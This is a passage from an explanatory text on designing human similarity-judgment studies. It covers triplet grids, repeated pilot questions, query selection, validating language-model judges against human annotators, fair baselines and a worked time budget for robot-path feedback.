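A better display can save more time than a better format. Wilber, Kwak and Belongie (2014), in *Cost-Effective HITs for Relative Similarity Comparisons*, showed online workers a photograph of food beside a grid of n others and asked them to pick the k that would taste most similar. Each chosen picture counts as closer to the first photograph than each rejected one, which gives k(n − k) comparisons. Picking four from 16 took 9.6 seconds and gave 48 comparisons. An embedding built from these grids cost $0.75, while one of similar quality built from single triplets cost $5.00.

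The 48 comparisons are far from independent. There are 1,820 ways to pick four pictures from 16, so one screen conveys at most 10.8 bits, whereas 48 separate two-way answers could convey 48 bits. Wilber and colleagues found that a comparison from a grid was less useful than a randomly chosen one, but that the larger number of comparisons more than made up for this.

The saving in money also overstates the saving in time. Wilber and colleagues paid the same for a screen of any size, and the single triplets required 6.7 times as many screens. If a single triplet takes 2.5 to 3.5 seconds, the grid reduces human time by a factor of only about 1.7 to 2.4. The rest of the saving came from lower hourly pay. The median worker earned $3.76 an hour on the largest grids and about $10 on the smallest. The comparison is approximate because the researchers generated the single-triplet answers from an embedding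 fitted to the grid answers, instead of collecting them from people.

Grids work for photographs because people can take in many at once. People can't watch 16 robot arms at the same time, so most of the time needed to answer a question about robot paths is spent watching them.

### A pilot with repeated questions

Before collecting thousands of answers, a designer should give a few people some of the same questions twice. Suppose a question has two options and a person picks the wrong one with probability e, independently each time. Their two answers match with probability

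$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

This is 82% if e is 0.1 and 68% if e is 0.2. With 100 repeated questions, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, enough to tell a usable question from a hopeless one. Several people should also answer the same questions, because their disagreement gives the noise ceiling.

Repeating questions is more useful for measuring errors than for training. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) used simulations to compare collecting several answers to each of 2,000 triplets with collecting the same total number of answers on randomly drawn triplets. When judges made many mistakes, the random triplets produced an embedding that predicted other answers better. The main study should therefore repeat only enough questions to monitor quality.

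Questions with a known answer can catch people who aren't paying attention. Demiralp and colleagues included identical items and excluded anyone who failed 40% or more of these checks. Wilber and colleagues used a fifth of their grids as checks, but the answers were so good that they didn't need to exclude anyone. A pilot can show whether a study needs that many checks.

Simulating the study first can also help. *Synthesis and Perceptual Scaling of High Resolution Naturalistic Images Using Stable Diffusion* (2024) had ten variations of each object, which gave 360 possible triplets per object, and used simulations to decide how many answers and judges it needed. The published study gave people 12 practice questions, then 288 recorded ones in six blocks with breaks in between.

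### Choosing the questions

*Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) reports that choosing triplets at random always gave lower error than the other strategies its laboratory tried over many years, including asking about the triplets whose answers the learner is least sure of. *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings* (2019) proposes a way of choosing uncertain triplets, but its practical advice is to ask as many random questions as possible. Random choice may do better because human answers contain mistakes. *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) notes that most earlier selection methods assumed that the true order of the distances could be determined with certainty.

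The evidence is mixed. Wilber and colleagues write that an adaptive method did not outperform random triplets, although their own table shows it had a lower error at the same cost (0.403 against 0.477). Random choice is still a good default because it is simple and gives the designer an unbiased sample for testing.

If the items change during learning, as they did in Ding and colleagues' search for varied robot behaviours, a designer should spread the questions over the whole process. The designer can still draw triplets at random from the current solutions.

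### Pooling judges or modelling each one

Triplet answers are easier to combine than ratings. One person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Triplets avoid this problem, and *Material fictions* gives that as a reason to use them in online studies. But people can still disagree about which features matter, so a pooled embedding can still be a compromise. *VICE* suggests that pooled answers may call for a model that treats each choice as probabilistic, which allows for some disagreement.

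Modelling one person separately takes many answers. In some of the experiments in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023), each participant completed 1,000 trials over ten sessions. In each trial, they ranked eight items by similarity to a reference. Each ranking gives 28 pairwise comparisons, for a total of 28,000 per person. As with grids, this count overstates the information collected. Eight items have 40,320 possible orders, so a ranking conveys at most 15.3 bits, while 28 independent comparisons could convey 28 bits.

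As a compromise, the designer can train one embedding on everyone's answers and then fit a few feature weights for each person. To test whether the weights are worth fitting, the designer can predict each person's held-out answers with and without them. If the predictions hardly improve with the weights, the shared embedding is enough.

### AI judges as substitutes

A language model can answer far more questions than people can, but someone has to check that its answers are a good substitute for human ones. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to judge the latents of sparse autoencoders. The model received a written description of a latent and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it. The latent's score was the share of correct predictions. Three annotators then did the same task for 30 latents, writing their own descriptions and making 450 predictions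 each. GPT-5-mini's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between its scores and theirs was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 for individual annotators.

These two figures are compatible because the match rate counts individual predictions, while the correlation depends on how much the latents differ from one another. A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions, spread over 30 latents. Each disagreement changes a latent's score by one prediction in one direction or the other. If they fall at random, the two judges' scores for a latent differ by a standard deviation σ_e of about 0.64 predictions. If σ_h is the standard deviation of the human scores across latents, and the differences are unrelated to those scores, the correlation is

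$$r = \frac{\sigma_h}{\sqrt{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

With σ_h = 0.7, r is 0.74. If the latents varied more, with σ_h = 3, the same 12 disagreements would give r = 0.98. The latents in this study probably had similar scores, since the five training methods that Jin and colleagues compared all averaged between 0.88 and 0.92.

Raw agreement can also be high because one answer is much more common than the other. If two judges each say "yes" to a random 5% of texts, they agree 90.5% of the time without reading any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect.

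A value of 0.74 is probably good enough for discarding incoherent latents, but not for choosing among the four best methods, whose averages differ by only 0.012. The human check also covered latents from only two of the five methods, so it could not show whether GPT-5-mini scored any of the other three more leniently.

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked a harder kind of judgment against human ratings. Its system generates explanations of how the inputs that activate a feature relate to the feature's effect on the model's output, and a language model scores each explanation from 1 to 5. Two researchers rated 40 of these explanations without seeing the system's scores or each other's ratings. The system's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the two researchers' ratings. On whether an explanation passed, the system's decisions matched the researchers'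 95% and 92.5% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83.

The AI judge was thus about as close to each expert as the experts were to each other, at least on pass decisions. But with 40 features, an agreement of 95% is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 99%. Liu and colleagues also deliberately chose features with low, middle and high scores. This ensures that the check includes bad explanations, but it widens the spread of scores and so tends to raise the correlation. When a second AI judge rescored explanations from the full set of 250 features, its rank correlation with the first was only 0.65, and the two agreed on 80.4% of pass decisions.

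The sample of items that people use to check the AI judge should have a random part, which estimates how often the judge is wrong in normal use, and a part chosen to include rare answers and scores near the pass mark. It should cover every method or group that the designer plans to compare. At least two people should judge the same items without seeing the AI's answers. Otherwise, the designer can't tell whether a disagreement means the AI is wrong or the question is ambiguous. The designer should report the correlation and kappa as well as the match rate, and keep the two parts of the sample separate when estimating the overall error.

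### A fair test of the feedback

A learner usually improves when it receives more information, so a gain over no feedback is weak evidence that the study was worth running. The designer needs several comparisons that all use the same procedure to learn the final task.

| Alternative | What it would mean to beat it |
|---|---|
| A random representation | The answers contain useful information |
| A pretrained representation without new human answers | People supplied something that pretraining had not |
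| The same representation trained on shuffled answers | The gain comes from the content of the answers, not from extra training |
| Output feedback that took the same human time | The answers were a better use of people's time |

The last comparison is the most important, and few studies make it. In their simulations, Bobu and colleagues compared similarity questions with preferences using the same number of answers for each. If a similarity question takes 20 seconds and a preference takes 10, a fair test would compare 1,000 similarity answers with 2,000 preferences. The total for human time should also include instructions, practice, quality checks and any demonstrations.

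The test should use people, tasks and judgments that were held out of training. If the test users also supplied the training answers, the designer can't tell whether a new user would benefit. New tasks show whether the representation helps when people's wishes change. Held-out judgments detect overfitting, but if they are about items used in training, the learner may do well only because it has learned where those items belong. Avitan and Golan avoided this by testing on images that did not appear in training.

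The final measure should be independent of whatever supplied the training answers. It wasn't for the varied pictures described earlier, because DreamSim provided both the training answers and the final scores. For a robot, the obvious independent measure is how often it does what a new user wants.

### When the best-fitting model is the wrong one

Many studies judge a representation by fitting a linear map from it to human answers and measuring how well the result predicts new ones. Suppose people give equal weight to height h and laptop distance d when they compare mug paths. Robot A stores h and d, while robot B stores h and 0.1d, so B almost ignores the laptop. Without fitting, A predicts people's answers better. A fitted map can multiply B's second number by ten, and then both robots make the same predictions. If the answers are noisy, B may score slightly higher by chance.

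Because of mistakes like this, the right model won less than 80% of the time in Avitan and Golan's simulations, even with millions of answers. It won less than half the time with 100,000 answers, and less than 20% of the time with a few thousand. Giving every model the same number of features didn't help. Mistakes were more common when fitting had greatly changed the distances within the model that generated the answers.

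Less flexible maps made the right model easier to identify but predicted people's real answers less accurately. Evaluation with fitting and evaluation without it are each insufficient alone, so a designer should report both. The score without fitting matters most if the designer plans to use the embedding's distances directly.

Avitan and Golan also suggest asking questions on which the models disagree, which is another reason not to choose questions at random. Before collecting any answers, a designer can repeat Avitan and Golan's simulation with the candidate models and the planned number of questions. If the simulation often picks the wrong model, the real study probably will too.

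### An invented budget

Suppose a company plans to ask 1,000 similarity questions about robot paths. Each takes 20 seconds, because the judge has to watch three paths, so the total is 20,000 seconds, or 5.6 hours. With the resulting representation, each new user can answer 80 fewer preference questions and still get a robot that performs equally well. A preference question takes ten seconds, so each user saves 800 seconds. The number of users needed to repay the cost is

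$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 20}{80 \times 10} = 25$$

The answer is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change | Users needed |
|---|---|
| Practice and quality checks add 20% to the judges' time | 30 |
| Each user must also answer 20 similarity questions | 50 |
| A pretrained representation already saves 60 of the 80 preferences | 100 |
| Each preference question takes 20 seconds | 13 |

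The saving of 80 questions is an estimate. If a pilot suggests that the true figure is between 20 and 140, the company would need from 15 to 100 users. It should price the two kinds of time differently if it pays its judges but not its users, or if only experts can answer one of the questions. A representation that prevents a serious accident could be worth the effort even if it saved no questions.

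The similarity questions make up for the judges' time after 25 users, but the company should also check whether another use of those 5.6 hours would have saved users more questions. The judges could have answered 2,000 preference questions in that time, and the company could have trained the representation on those. If that saved each user 50 questions, it would take 40 users to make up for the judges' time, and the similarity questions would be the better choice. If it saved each user 90, the company should have asked for preferences instead.
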